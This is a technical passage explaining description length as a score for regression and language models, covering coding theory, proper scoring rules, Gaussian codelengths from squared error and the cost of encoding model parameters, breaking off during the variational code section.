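# Description length as a measure of neural language and regression models

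## How a prediction becomes a number of bits

Description length scores a statistical model by the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to store a set of data exactly with the model's help, plus the bits needed to convey the model itself. A lower score is better. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. Statisticians have used description length since the late 1960s to choose between models of different sizes, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks. It works for any model that gives probabilities, such as a regression model, which predicts a number with some spread around it, or a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it.

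Prediction and storage are connected because regular data have short descriptions. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. In the third, zeros are about four times as common as ones. Nobody can predict every digit, but zero is usually the right guess, which is enough to compress the string to about 0.72 bits per digit. Most real data resemble this third string in being partly predictable, with a remainder that looks like noise.

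### A sender, a receiver and a budget

To make this exact, we usually imagine that Alice wants to send some data to Bob in as few bits as possible. Before she sees the data, they agree on a code, which assigns a string of zeros and ones to every message she might need to send. They have to agree beforehand because anyone who has seen the data can design a code that sends them as the single digit 1, and such a code isn't evidence of anything.

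Suppose there are three possible messages, a, b and c. Alice can send 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. Bob can read a long string of these codewords without separators, because no codeword is the beginning of another. If the codewords were 0, 10 and 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either "a, b" or "c, a".

In any code that Bob can read in this way, the sum of 2^−L over all codewords, where L is a codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. For example, once Alice and Bob use 0 as a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all strings. Using 10 rules out another quarter, and using 11 rules out the rest. Because shorter codewords rule out more strings, a code can use them for only a few messages.

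Probabilities are subject to the same limit, since they also add up to 1. Any list of probabilities therefore defines a code, in which an outcome with probability p gets a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 gets 2, and one with probability 1/1024 gets 10. Conversely, the codeword lengths of any code imply a set of probabilities. If Alice and Bob each have a copy of the same predictor, they don't need a written table of codewords, because they can derive the code from the predictor's probabilities.

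The budget also explains why a short code is informative. Under any code, at most a fraction 2^−k of binary strings of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. Grünwald points out that if Alice and Bob fix the code in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a string of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. Luck can't plausibly explain a saving of thousands of bits, so a predictor that achieves one must have captured some regularity in the data.

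### Three outcomes, two models

The table compares two example models that each made three predictions. For each prediction, it lists the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred and the corresponding code length in bits.

| Outcome | First model | Cost | Rival | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/64 | 6 bits |
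| Total | | 6 bits | | 8 bits |

The rival tied on the first outcome and did better on the second. It then gave the next outcome a probability of only 1/64, which added 6 bits to its codelength and outweighed both good predictions. Each halving of the probability adds another bit, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a model gives probability zero to something that happens, its codelength is infinite.

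Adding up the bits is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The first model gave the whole sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) = 6. In general, for data x₁ to xₙ,

codelength = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = −log₂ P(x₁ … xₙ).

Statisticians call the right-hand side the negative log-likelihood. Machine-learning researchers call it the total log loss or cross-entropy loss, and they train language models and classifiers to minimize it. These names refer to the same quantity, but its unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and natural logarithms, which most software uses, give nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the two models above scored 4.16 and 5.55 nats. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude that standard language-model training already optimizes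 for compression, even if the model is never used to compress a file.

### Arithmetic coding

A codeword has a whole number of bits, but −log₂ p is usually not a whole number. An outcome with probability 0.9 has an ideal length of about 0.15 bits, yet the shortest possible codeword is one bit long. If Alice sent a thousand such outcomes one codeword at a time, she would use at least 1,000 bits, compared with an ideal total of about 152.

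Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by encoding the whole sequence as a single number between 0 and 1. Alice divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the predictor's probabilities. She keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, divides it in the same way using the predictor's probabilities for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the sequence. Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with the four letters "AIXI". Their model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first step leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the next interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 0.6 times as wide. After two more letters, Alice picks a binary fraction that identifies the remaining interval, and the seven digits 0101010 are enough.

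To decode Alice's number, Bob runs the same predictor and cuts the interval in the same places. The piece that contains her number gives him the first symbol. He feeds that symbol to his predictor, gets the probabilities for the second, and repeats the process.

The width of the final interval equals the probability the model gave to the whole sequence, and specifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits. Rounding happens once per sequence instead of once per symbol. *Lossless Compression* (2025), a proposal to judge time-series models by compressed size, puts the typical excess at under 2 bits for an entire sequence, which is negligible for a dataset that takes thousands of bits to encode.

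Someone who wants only the score can skip the encoding. Grünwald stresses that the theory concerns the lengths of codes, not the codewords. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) makes the same point for practice, noting that a model's loss is enough to estimate how well it would compress data.

A practical compressor is harder to build. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) lists the obstacles. The sender and receiver must each run a large language model once for every token (a word or fragment of a word), which can be prohibitively slow, and each must store many gigabytes of parameters, the numbers set by training. Worse, the two copies of the model must produce exactly the same probabilities. Graphics processors on different machines may add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes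 the rounding. A tiny mismatch can make the receiver decode a wrong token, and because that token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, the rest of the message can be corrupted. Adler and Tang designed a coding method that tolerates small mismatches but makes the message modestly longer. These obstacles don't affect codelength as a score, because an evaluator computes it from one set of predictions on one machine.

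### Why honest probabilities give the shortest code

A model's expected code length, calculated from its own probabilities, is shortest when it reports those probabilities unchanged. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she states 70%, her expected code length is 0.88 bits. If she states 90%, the code is a little shorter when it rains but takes 3.3 bits when it does not, and the expected length rises to 1.10 bits. If she states 50%, the length is exactly 1 bit. Stating the real belief also gives the shortest expected code for any other belief and any number of possible outcomes.

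Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as a score whose expected penalty is smallest only when the stated distribution equals the true one. They credit the result for log loss to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. In coding terms, the code built from the data's true distribution is the shortest on average. A code built from any other distribution wastes bits, and the average waste is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For the forecaster who states 90%, the waste averages 0.22 bits per day.

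Plausible-looking scores can fail this test. One example is the "linear score", which rewards a forecaster with the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, she expects a higher reward for claiming certainty (0.70) than for reporting 70% (0.58). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this score also fails for predictions of continuous quantities.

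The Brier score is another proper rule. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). If the three outcomes in the table above were yes-or-no events, the first model would score 1.58 in total and the rival 1.47. Lower is better, so the rival does better on the Brier score, even though it lost by 2 bits on log loss. Three outcomes are a tiny sample, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Proper rules are sure to agree only that the true distribution ranks first.

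Log loss depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, it is the only proper scoring rule with this property, apart from rescaling it or adding a term that does not depend on the forecast. Bernardo thought this property was a virtue. Some atmospheric scientists disagree, because a forecaster who put most of her probability on 19 degrees gets no credit for being close when the temperature is 20. Interpreting log loss as a code length does not settle this dispute, but it gives the number a concrete meaning that few other scores have.

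Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same cases, and this also applies to codelengths. A model with a short code for easy data may well be worse than one with a long code for hard data.

### Why fit alone is not enough

So far Alice and Bob have shared the predictor from the start. If Alice can choose the predictor after seeing her data, the score is no longer meaningful. Grünwald's example is a Markov chain, a model that predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. If that number is large enough, the chain can memorise the whole sequence and give every symbol probability 1, which makes the codelength of the data zero. But Bob does not have this chain, and describing it to him takes about as many bits as sending the data.

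The minimum description length principle, or MDL, closes the loophole by charging for both. In its simplest form it prefers the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the codelength of the data D under it. A richer model has to earn its keep: each extra bit of description must save at least one bit of data. Nothing in the rule requires that any candidate be true. Two models can both be wrong about how the data arose, and one of them can still give the shorter description.

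Including a model's parameters can make the description much longer. Delétang and colleagues compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Without the parameters, the compressed text was 8.9% of its original size, against 32.3% for the common tool gzip. With the parameters included, at two bytes each, the total was 1,408.9%, or about fourteen times the size of the original text. That figure depends heavily on the amount of text, because the same parameters could be used to compress far more. It also depends on sending the parameters one by one, which is only one way to encode a model and often a very inefficient one for neural networks.

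The principle has several origins. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently studied the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. This length measures the string's regularity, but no program can compute it for every string. Wallace and Boulton's *An information measure for classification* (1968) took a more practical approach. It treated a classification, such as a sorting of specimens into species, as a way of encoding the specimens' attributes, and judged the classification by how short the encoding was. In the first tests of their program, SNOB, its classifications agreed well with conventional taxonomy. By Grünwald's account, Jorma Rissanen developed MDL from 1978 onwards mostly independently of that work, inspired mainly by Kolmogorov's ideas and Hirotugu Akaike's criterion for model selection.

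In 1984 Philip Dawid proposed the prequential approach to statistics, which judges a model by its successive forecasts, each made only from earlier data. Rissanen brought codes based on such forecasts into MDL the same year. These codes account for the model without sending its parameters, because Bob can train his own copy on the data he has already received.

### What the receiver already knows

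Every codelength depends on what Bob, the receiver, has before the message arrives. In *The information content of a multistate distribution*, Boulton and Wallace (1969) found that two existing formulas for the information content of a population gave different answers because they assumed different amounts of prior knowledge on the receiver's part. Once they added the information needed to convey that knowledge, the two formulas essentially agreed.

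In supervised learning, where a model predicts an output from an input, Bob by convention already has all the inputs. In the example in Blier and Ollivier (2018), *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Alice and Bob both have the 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, and Alice sends only the labels. Without any learning, she treats the ten possible labels as equally likely and needs log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits for each picture's label, or about 199,000 bits for the collection. A model can use fewer bits only through some regularity in the labels or some connection between the pictures and the labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain that the bits needed to encode the inputs are left out because they have no bearing on the aim, which is to learn how outputs depend on inputs.

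Regression works the same way, except that Alice sends measured numbers instead of labels. Squared error is then the codelength under a Gaussian with fixed variance, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. A language model needs no separate inputs because the context for each token is the text Bob has already decoded, so Alice encodes each token only once.

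## Converting squared error into a Gaussian codelength

Most regression models output a single number for each case, such as the strength of a concrete sample or the brightness of a pixel. That number alone isn't enough to build a code, which requires a probability for every value that might occur. These probabilities usually come from a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on the prediction. Its variance s² sets its width. If the errors follow this distribution, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within s of the prediction. The closer an outcome is to the prediction, the shorter its codeword.

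*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) stresses that using this curve only means fitting a Gaussian model to the data, without assuming anything about the true distribution. If the errors aren't Gaussian, Bob still decodes every value correctly, but the message is longer than it would have been with a curve that matched their shape better.

### From a curve to bits

A Gaussian curve gives a probability density, which is a probability per unit of length. To get a probability, Alice has to multiply the density by the width of an interval, and the data supply that width. No instrument records infinitely many digits. If it records values to the nearest d, the rounding step, then a recorded value y stands for an interval of width d. The probability of that interval under a prediction ŷ is approximately

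P(y) = d × (1/√(2πs²)) × exp(−(y − ŷ)² / (2s²)).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(y) = ½ log₂(2πs²) + (y − ŷ)² / (2s² ln 2) − log₂ d.

The ln 2 in the middle term converts nats to bits, since the exponential in the Gaussian has a natural base.

Suppose the model predicts 3.00 with s = 0.2, and the instrument, which records to the nearest 0.01, shows 3.10. The density at 3.10 is 1.76, so the probability is 0.0176 and the codelength is 5.83 bits. A perfect prediction would have reduced it only to 5.65 bits. If the instrument had shown 3.60, an error of three times s, the codelength would have been 12.14 bits.

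For n outputs with the same variance and the same rounding step, the bits add up to

codelength = (n/2) log₂(2πs²) + SSE / (2s² ln 2) − n log₂ d,

where SSE is the sum of the squared errors. The mean squared error, or MSE, is SSE/n. The count n refers to individual numbers, so 200 observations with three outputs each give n = 600.

### Negative bits and the rounding step

People often leave out the last term and report minus the logarithm of the density as if it were a codelength. A density can exceed 1, so the result can be negative, which is impossible for the length of a message. For example, a Gaussian with s = 0.2 has a density of 1.99 at its centre, so a perfect prediction would have a codelength of −1.0 bits. The omitted term, −log₂ 0.01, adds 6.64 bits.

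Negative values are common in published tables. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) reports results for variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that reduce an image to a short list of features and reconstruct the image from them. On small colour photographs of house numbers, one of the Gaussian models scores −3,333 nats per image, while models that give probabilities to discrete pixel intensities score roughly 9,000 to 11,000. These scores aren't comparable until the rounding term is added to the Gaussian one. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels and three colours, which makes 2,352 values. If intensities run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, the rounding term adds ln 255, or 5.54 nats, for each value. This raises the Gaussian score to about 9,700, which is within the discrete models' range.

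A density score is the same as a codelength with d = 1, which is why Grünwald describes it as encoding the values "at unit precision". The term −n log₂ d doesn't depend on the predictions, so it cancels in a comparison of two models on the same data. Ollivier (2014) drops it for this reason in *Auto-encoders*. The term does affect the total number of bits and any comparison between a density model and a discrete one.

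The rounding step also matters when the units change. Converting a dataset from metres to centimetres makes every value, every error and s 100 times larger, so the first term of the formula rises by log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, per output. The rounding step also becomes numerically 100 times larger, so the last term falls by 6.64 bits. The middle term doesn't change because SSE and s² grow by the same factor. The total codelength is therefore unchanged, as it should be, since the message encodes the same measurements. But the MSE grows 10,000-fold, and a density score rises by 6.64 bits per output because it leaves out the rounding term.

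A recent estimate in biology depends on units in this way. In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained neural networks to fill in hidden measurements of gene activity in human cells. He extrapolated the MSE to networks of unlimited size, got 1.444, and used the Gaussian formula to convert it to 2.312 bits of irreducible uncertainty per hidden value. The calculation has no rounding step, so these are bits at unit precision on the scale he used, the natural logarithm of one plus normalised activity. With base-2 logarithms, the same data would give 2.84 bits. Kendiukhov calls the conversion heuristic and says the result isn't a universal biological constant. The difference in bits between two models doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. As his networks grew from 533 parameters to 19 million, the validation MSE fell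 from 2.101 to 1.462, a reduction of 0.26 bits per value.

Unlike switching between two kinds of logarithm, switching from raw values to logarithms makes equal steps unequal, so there is no longer a single step size d. If one model predicts a price and another predicts its logarithm, the comparison is fair only when both assign probabilities to the same recorded prices.

Multiplying the density by d assumes that the curve is nearly flat across one step, which is an excellent approximation at d = 0.01 and s = 0.2. But if s shrinks to a fifth of d, the formula gives a perfectly predicted value a "probability" of 1.99, and the codelength is negative again even though the rounding step is included. The actual probability is the area under the curve between the two edges of the interval, which is 0.988 and gives a codelength of 0.02 bits. An evaluator whose model predicts almost to the last recorded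 digit should compute that area instead.

### Codelength with a fixed variance

If Alice and Bob fix s² in advance, only the SSE term depends on the predictions. Since SSE is n times MSE,

codelength = constant + n × MSE / (2s² ln 2).

The codelength is linear in MSE, with a slope determined by the variance. Suppose Model A has an MSE of 0.04 and Model B has an MSE of 0.05 on the same 1,000 outputs. With a variance of 1, the gap between their codelengths is 1,000 × 0.01 / (2 ln 2), or about 7 bits. With a variance of 0.04, the gap is 25 times as large, or about 180 bits. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the gap is larger with the smaller variance because the Gaussian density falls faster as the error grows.

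A fixed variance is reasonable when the noise level is known beforehand, for example from calibrating a detector. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry*, Asensio Ramos's study of polarised light from the Sun, gives one formula for this case and another for when the noise level is unknown. In machine learning, the variance is more often fixed unintentionally. Rybkin and colleagues point out that training on squared error amounts to fixing the variance, usually at 1, whether or not that suits the data.

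Fixing the variance at one can give a very poor score. In one experiment on house-number images, a VAE with unit variance scored 2,184 nats per image. The constant ½ ln(2π), summed over 2,352 values, accounts for 2,161 of those nats, so almost none of the score reflects how well the network reconstructs the image. With a single learned variance, the same kind of network scored about 5,500 nats better.

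### Codelength with a tuned variance

Instead of choosing s² in advance, Alice can look for the value that makes the code shortest. Per output and in nats, the part of the codelength that depends on s² is

½ ln s² + MSE / (2s²).

Its derivative with respect to s² is 1/(2s²) − MSE/(2s⁴), which is zero exactly when s² = MSE. Any smaller or larger variance gives a longer code, so the best variance is the MSE. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* adds that finding the predictions with the lowest MSE and then setting the variance gives the same result as optimising both together. An evaluator can therefore compute a codelength for an ordinary regression model after training, using only its MSE and the number of outputs.

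With s² = MSE, the middle term of the full formula becomes n/(2 ln 2), which equals (n/2) log₂ e. Merging it with the first term gives the variance-tuned codelength:

codelength = (n/2) log₂(2πe × MSE) − n log₂ d.

Halving the MSE saves half a bit per output, at any level of error. Halving the square root of the MSE, which is the typical size of an error, saves a whole bit because it divides the MSE by four. Ollivier describes the change from squared error to codelength as a move from absolute to relative error, because reducing an error from 10 to 5 saves as many bits as reducing it from 0.010 to 0.005.

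The formula can also be written with a single logarithm. Each output takes log₂(4.13 × √MSE / d) bits, as many as it takes to pick one of 4.13 × √MSE / d equally likely values. Model A has a typical error of 0.2, or 20 rounding steps of 0.01, so Bob is as uncertain about each reading as if he had to choose among about 83 equally likely values. Picking one of them takes log₂ 83, or about 6.37, bits.

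The table gives the total codelengths of the two models, in bits, for n = 1,000 and d = 0.01.

| Variance | Model A (MSE 0.04) | Model B (MSE 0.05) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 7,998.5 | 8,005.7 | 7 |
| 0.05 for both | 6,385.7 | 6,530.0 | 144 |
| 0.04 for both | 6,369.0 | 6,549.4 | 180 |
| Tuned to each model | 6,369.0 | 6,530.0 | 161 |

Part of the 180-bit gap comes from giving Model B a variance that suits Model A, so the larger gap is not stronger evidence for Model A. When each model has its own best variance, the gap is 161 bits and reflects only the difference in their errors.

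The logarithm falls without limit as errors approach zero. Ollivier warns that predicting one output to 100 digits could then make up for 100 bad predictions, which would be sensible only if the data really had 100 significant digits. An observed error of zero means that the error is smaller than the rounding step. He suggests replacing MSE with MSE + d² inside the logarithm, so that reducing errors below about the precision of the data barely shortens the code.

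### The price of a wrong variance

Subtracting the tuned codelength from the codelength at some other variance gives the number of bits that the other variance wastes. With r = MSE/s², the waste per output is

½ ln(2πs²) + r/2 − ½ ln(2π × MSE) − ½ = (r − 1 − ln r) / 2 nats.

The waste is zero when r = 1 and positive otherwise. Near r = 1 it is roughly (r − 1)²/4 nats per output, so small mistakes have little effect. For example, an MSE 10% above the variance wastes only 3.4 bits over 1,000 outputs. Larger mistakes waste much more, and the amount depends on whether r is above or below 1, as the following table of wasted bits per output shows.

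| Variance is wrong by a factor of | Too large | Too small |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 4.83 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 68.1 |

If Alice's variance is too large, she spreads probability over values that rarely occur, and the extra codelength grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the variance is wrong. If it is too small, she assigns very low probability to ordinary errors, and the extra codelength grows roughly in proportion to that factor. When the variance has to be guessed, a high guess is therefore safer than a low one.

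This also explains why the gap in the example nearly vanished at a variance of 1. That variance is 25 times too large for Model A and 20 times too large for Model B, so it adds 1,629 avoidable bits to A's codelength and 1,476 to B's. The difference of 154 bits cancels most of the 161-bit advantage that A, the better model, would otherwise have.

Rybkin and colleagues' results show the same asymmetry. VAE researchers often keep the variance fixed and tune a weight, β, that balances reconstruction error against the codelength of the features. This has the same effect as changing the variance by hand. Of the five values of β that Rybkin and colleagues tried on the house numbers, 0.01 gave the best score, −3,186 nats. Raising β to 0.1 gave −1,223, and lowering it to 0.001 gave 21. The networks were trained separately for each β, so their errors also differed, but the direction agrees with the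 formula. Learning the variance during training gave a better score than all five values.

### Sending the variance

Alice computes the best variance from the outputs, which Bob doesn't have yet. Without the variance, he can't reconstruct the Gaussian curve she used, so he can't decode anything. In *A Minimum Message Length Criterion for Robust Linear Regression*, Wong, Makalic and Schmidt (2018) face the same problem with a constant that they tune to the data. They conclude that the message must include the constant, and they allow ½ log n for it.

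The number of bits needed to state an estimate depends on how precisely the data determine it. Asensio Ramos explains that the uncertainty of a typical estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so digits beyond that precision carry no information. Stating an estimate to a precision of 1/√n takes about ½ log₂ n bits, plus a constant that depends on the range of values Alice and Bob allow for. For n = 1,000, the ½ log₂ n term is about 5 bits.

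By the waste formula, this precision is enough. For Gaussian errors, an estimated variance is typically off by a fraction √(2/n) of its value, or 4.5% for 1,000 outputs. If Alice rounds the variance by that much, she wastes about (2/n)/4 nats per output, which adds up to half a nat (0.72 bits) over n outputs, whatever the value of n.

Sending a better variance takes five bits, far fewer than the 1,629 extra bits Model A needs at a variance of 1. But with 1,000 outputs, sending one takes more bits than it saves if the agreed variance is already within about 12% of the MSE. When each model has one tuned variance, the added bits are the same for both and cancel in the comparison. Wong and colleagues use this argument for the parameters that all their candidate models share. It no longer works if one model has a single tuned variance and another has 500.

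Alice can avoid sending the variance by using one that Bob already knows. It might come from an earlier dataset they both have, or she might keep updating it from the outputs he has already decoded, as in a prequential code. She then wastes bits if this variance doesn't match the MSE on the new data. Suppose a model has an MSE of 0.02 on its training data and 0.04 on new data. If Alice uses the training MSE as the variance, r is 2, and she wastes 0.22 bits per output, or 221 bits over 1,000 outputs. Tuning the variance on the new data would hide this overconfidence and add 5 bits to the message for sending the variance. Which codelength to report depends on whether the evaluation should include the model's estimate of its own error.

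The same issue arises during training. Rybkin and colleagues compute the variance from each small batch of images and then score that batch with it, which they note biases the score. They suggest taking the variance from a different batch or from a running average. In their tests, using the same batch did little harm because the estimate from one batch had a standard error of only 2%.

### When squared error and codelength disagree

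For a single kind of output with one shared variance, MSE and codelength always rank models in the same order. Codelength increases linearly with MSE when the variance is fixed, and logarithmically when it is tuned. A researcher who only wants to know which model is best therefore doesn't need the conversion, though it does change the size of the gaps between models.

The agreement depends on setting the variance the same way for both models. If Model A has a variance of 1 and Model B has a variance of 0.05, B's code is 1,468 bits shorter even though its predictions are worse. The penalty on A is appropriate, because its variance implies errors of around 1 when its actual errors are around 0.2, and a user who relied on that variance would have been badly misinformed. Codelength depends on both the predictions and their stated uncertainty, while MSE depends only on the predictions.

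When models have several outputs, MSE and codelength can rank them differently even if every variance is tuned. If each output has its own variance, the best value is that output's MSE, as Ollivier derives, and minimising the codelength means minimising the sum of the logarithms of the MSEs instead of their sum. Suppose a lopsided model has MSEs of 0.01 and 1.0 on two outputs, and an even model has 0.1 and 0.2. The even model has the lower average MSE, 0.15 against 0.505. But the codelength depends on the product of the MSEs, which is 0.01 for the lopsided model and 0.02 for the even one, so the lopsided model's code is shorter by ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit per observation.

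If both models must instead use one variance for both outputs, the even model's code is 1.75 bits shorter per observation. Separate variances save the lopsided model 2.34 bits per observation and the even one only 0.08. The shared variance is far too large for the lopsided model's output with an error of 0.01 and too small for its output with an error of 1.0. In general, separate variances never lengthen the data part of the code, and they shorten it most when the outputs differ most in difficulty. Each additional variance takes about ½ log₂ n bits to send. For 1,000 observations that is about 5 bits, compared with savings of about 2,340 bits for the lopsided model and 85 for the even one.

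In one of Kendiukhov's largest networks, the MSE for a gene at the 90th percentile was about ten times that for a gene at the 10th, and more active genes had larger errors. His figure of 2.312 bits is based on a single variance for all 512 genes, so a code with a separate variance for each gene would probably be shorter.

Average MSE has another weakness when outputs have different units. If the first output in the two-model example is a length, re-expressing it in a unit one-tenth the size multiplies its MSEs by 100. The lopsided model then has MSEs of 1.0 and 1.0, and the even model has 10 and 0.2. The averages are 1.0 and 5.1, so the lopsided model now wins, although neither model's predictions have changed. The codelength difference is still half a bit, because the new unit adds the same amount to both models' sums of logarithms. Rescaling every output to the same spread makes the average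 independent of units, but Ollivier points out that it doesn't remove the disagreement between average MSE and codelength. Two outputs can vary equally and still differ in how predictable they are.

The sum of logarithms is not the right target for every purpose. If the harm from an error is proportional to its square, at the same rate for every output, then an engineer should minimise average MSE. Ollivier allows for such cases and recommends the compression view mainly for learning a representation of the data for a later task.

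Even there, the evidence for separate variances is mixed. When Rybkin and colleagues let the network set a variance for every pixel, the score on the house numbers improved from −3,349 to −3,592 nats, but the generated images became much worse. Their Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 22 to 115. The researchers suspect that the network fit the pixels it could predict most precisely at the expense of the rest, a trade that can improve a score based on a sum of logarithms. Those variances also changed from image to image, a case that needs separate treatment for sequential codes.

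### The logarithm of MSE as a training objective

If a network minimises only MSE, replacing MSE with its logarithm doesn't move the optimum. The logarithm matters when the objective has a second term. A small change in ½ ln MSE equals the change in MSE divided by twice the current MSE, so the same absolute improvement reduces the codelength more as the errors shrink. A fixed-variance code would behave the same way if we kept resetting its variance to the current MSE. With the logarithm, the second term doesn't need a new weight for each dataset or choice of units.

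Autoencoders were an early use for this idea. Ollivier worked it out in 2014 for autoencoders whose loss included the codelength of the features as its second term. Rybkin and colleagues turned it into a training method for VAEs, recomputing the variance from the current MSE at every step. Learning one shared variance by gradient descent already worked well and removed the need to search for β, though a carefully chosen learning rate could improve the result considerably. Calculating the variance directly from the MSE gave a good value immediately.

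A recent use is in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, which learn a separate one-variable function for each connection between units. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, try to make those functions readable as formulas. During training, their network chooses from a dictionary of terms such as sines, logarithms and polynomials, and it minimises

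½ ln(MSE + 10⁻¹²) + β k ln n / (2n),

where k is the expected number of active parameters, n is the number of training observations, and β is again an adjustable weight, though a different one from the weight in VAEs. The tiny constant guards against errors of zero. At β = 1 and with 800 observations, as in several of their experiments, a further parameter has to lower the MSE by about 0.8% to pay for itself, whether the output is in kelvins or megapascals.

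Bagrow and Bongard describe this as an objective motivated by description length and say it isn't a complete code. The count of active parameters is a smooth approximation, the MSE comes from small batches, and a network with several outputs pools the errors of its outputs, which amounts to using one variance for all of them.

Bagrow and Bongard compared the method with an ordinary KAN trained on plain MSE, using four real datasets. On two of them, aircraft-wing noise and power-plant output, the new networks were slightly more accurate as well as smaller. On concrete strength, the median network used 61 active functions instead of 448, and its typical test error rose from 4.90 to 5.27 megapascals. Under the tuned Gaussian code, that loss of accuracy adds log₂(5.27/4.90), or about 0.1 bits per prediction. The comparison can't show whether the logarithm made the networks smaller, because the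 dictionary and the penalty changed at the same time. Bagrow and Bongard also retrained the ordinary KAN with the logarithm of MSE, and short formulas still matched a smaller share of its learned functions than of the new networks' functions.

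## Counting the cost of the model itself

Bagrow and Bongard's penalty is ½ log₂ n bits for each active parameter, about as many bits as Alice used to state one variance. This is about right for a handful of parameters and plenty of data, but far too large for a neural network. For the 60,000 MNIST labels, the penalty is 7.94 bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters would take about 7.9 million bits to send, while the labels with no model take about 199,000. Even a network that predicted every label perfectly would need fewer than about 25,000 parameters to make the message shorter than the labels alone.

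Yet much larger networks predict new digits very well, so they must have found some regularity in the labels. According to Blier and Ollivier, a good model in the MDL sense needs only one good encoding, so a huge total may just mean that Alice picked a wasteful encoding.

We can compare the classical codes on a string of 100 binary digits, with 80 zeros and 20 ones in no particular order. Bob knows that each digit is a one with some fixed probability, but not what that probability is. If he knew it was 20%, the codelength would be 72.2 bits. No other probability fits the string better, so any bits Alice sends beyond 72.2 are needed because Bob doesn't know the model's single parameter.

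### Two-part codes

A two-part code is the sum L(H) + L(D | H) taken literally: Alice sends the parameters θ and then the data.

She has to round θ, because an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. Suppose she and Bob agree on ten possible settings: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Naming one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The best setting for this string is 25%, which encodes the digits in 73.2 bits, so the total is 76.5 bits. A grid of a hundred settings would add another 3.3 bits for naming the setting and save at most one bit on the digits.

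Gao, Li and Vitányi (2000), in *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, used a two-part code to choose the size of a small network that predicts the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its two joints. Each hidden unit has two incoming weights, two outgoing weights and a bias, which take 80 bits at 16 bits per number. For every training example that the network missed by more than a set tolerance, they added 64 bits to write out the correct position. An extra unit therefore shortened the total only if it brought at least two more examples within tolerance. With 100 training examples, the total was shortest at seven hidden units, while the error on new positions was lowest at eight. This is a good result for such a rough code, which adds no bits for errors within the tolerance and fixes the precision at 16 bits in advance instead of looking for the best value.

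Encoding every parameter at the same fixed precision takes too many bits for a large network, as the Llama 2 example showed, but there are better ways to round. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, start by encoding the weights with a Gaussian centred on zero, just as one encodes prediction errors. A weight's codelength then grows with its square, so minimising the total codelength means minimising squared error plus a multiple of the squared weights. This is weight decay, a standard way to discourage overfitting, and they regard its success as support for even a crude form of MDL. But the code still sends every weight to the same fine precision, which they call "a terrible waste of bits". Bob doesn't need most of a weight's digits if the predictions barely change when the weight moves by half its value.

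### The variational code and getting bits back

Hinton and van Camp's remedy is to send weights with noise in them. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution, P, for each weight. After training, Alice has a second distribution, Q, centred on a good value for the weight. Q is wide if the network tolerates errors in that weight and narrow if it doesn't.

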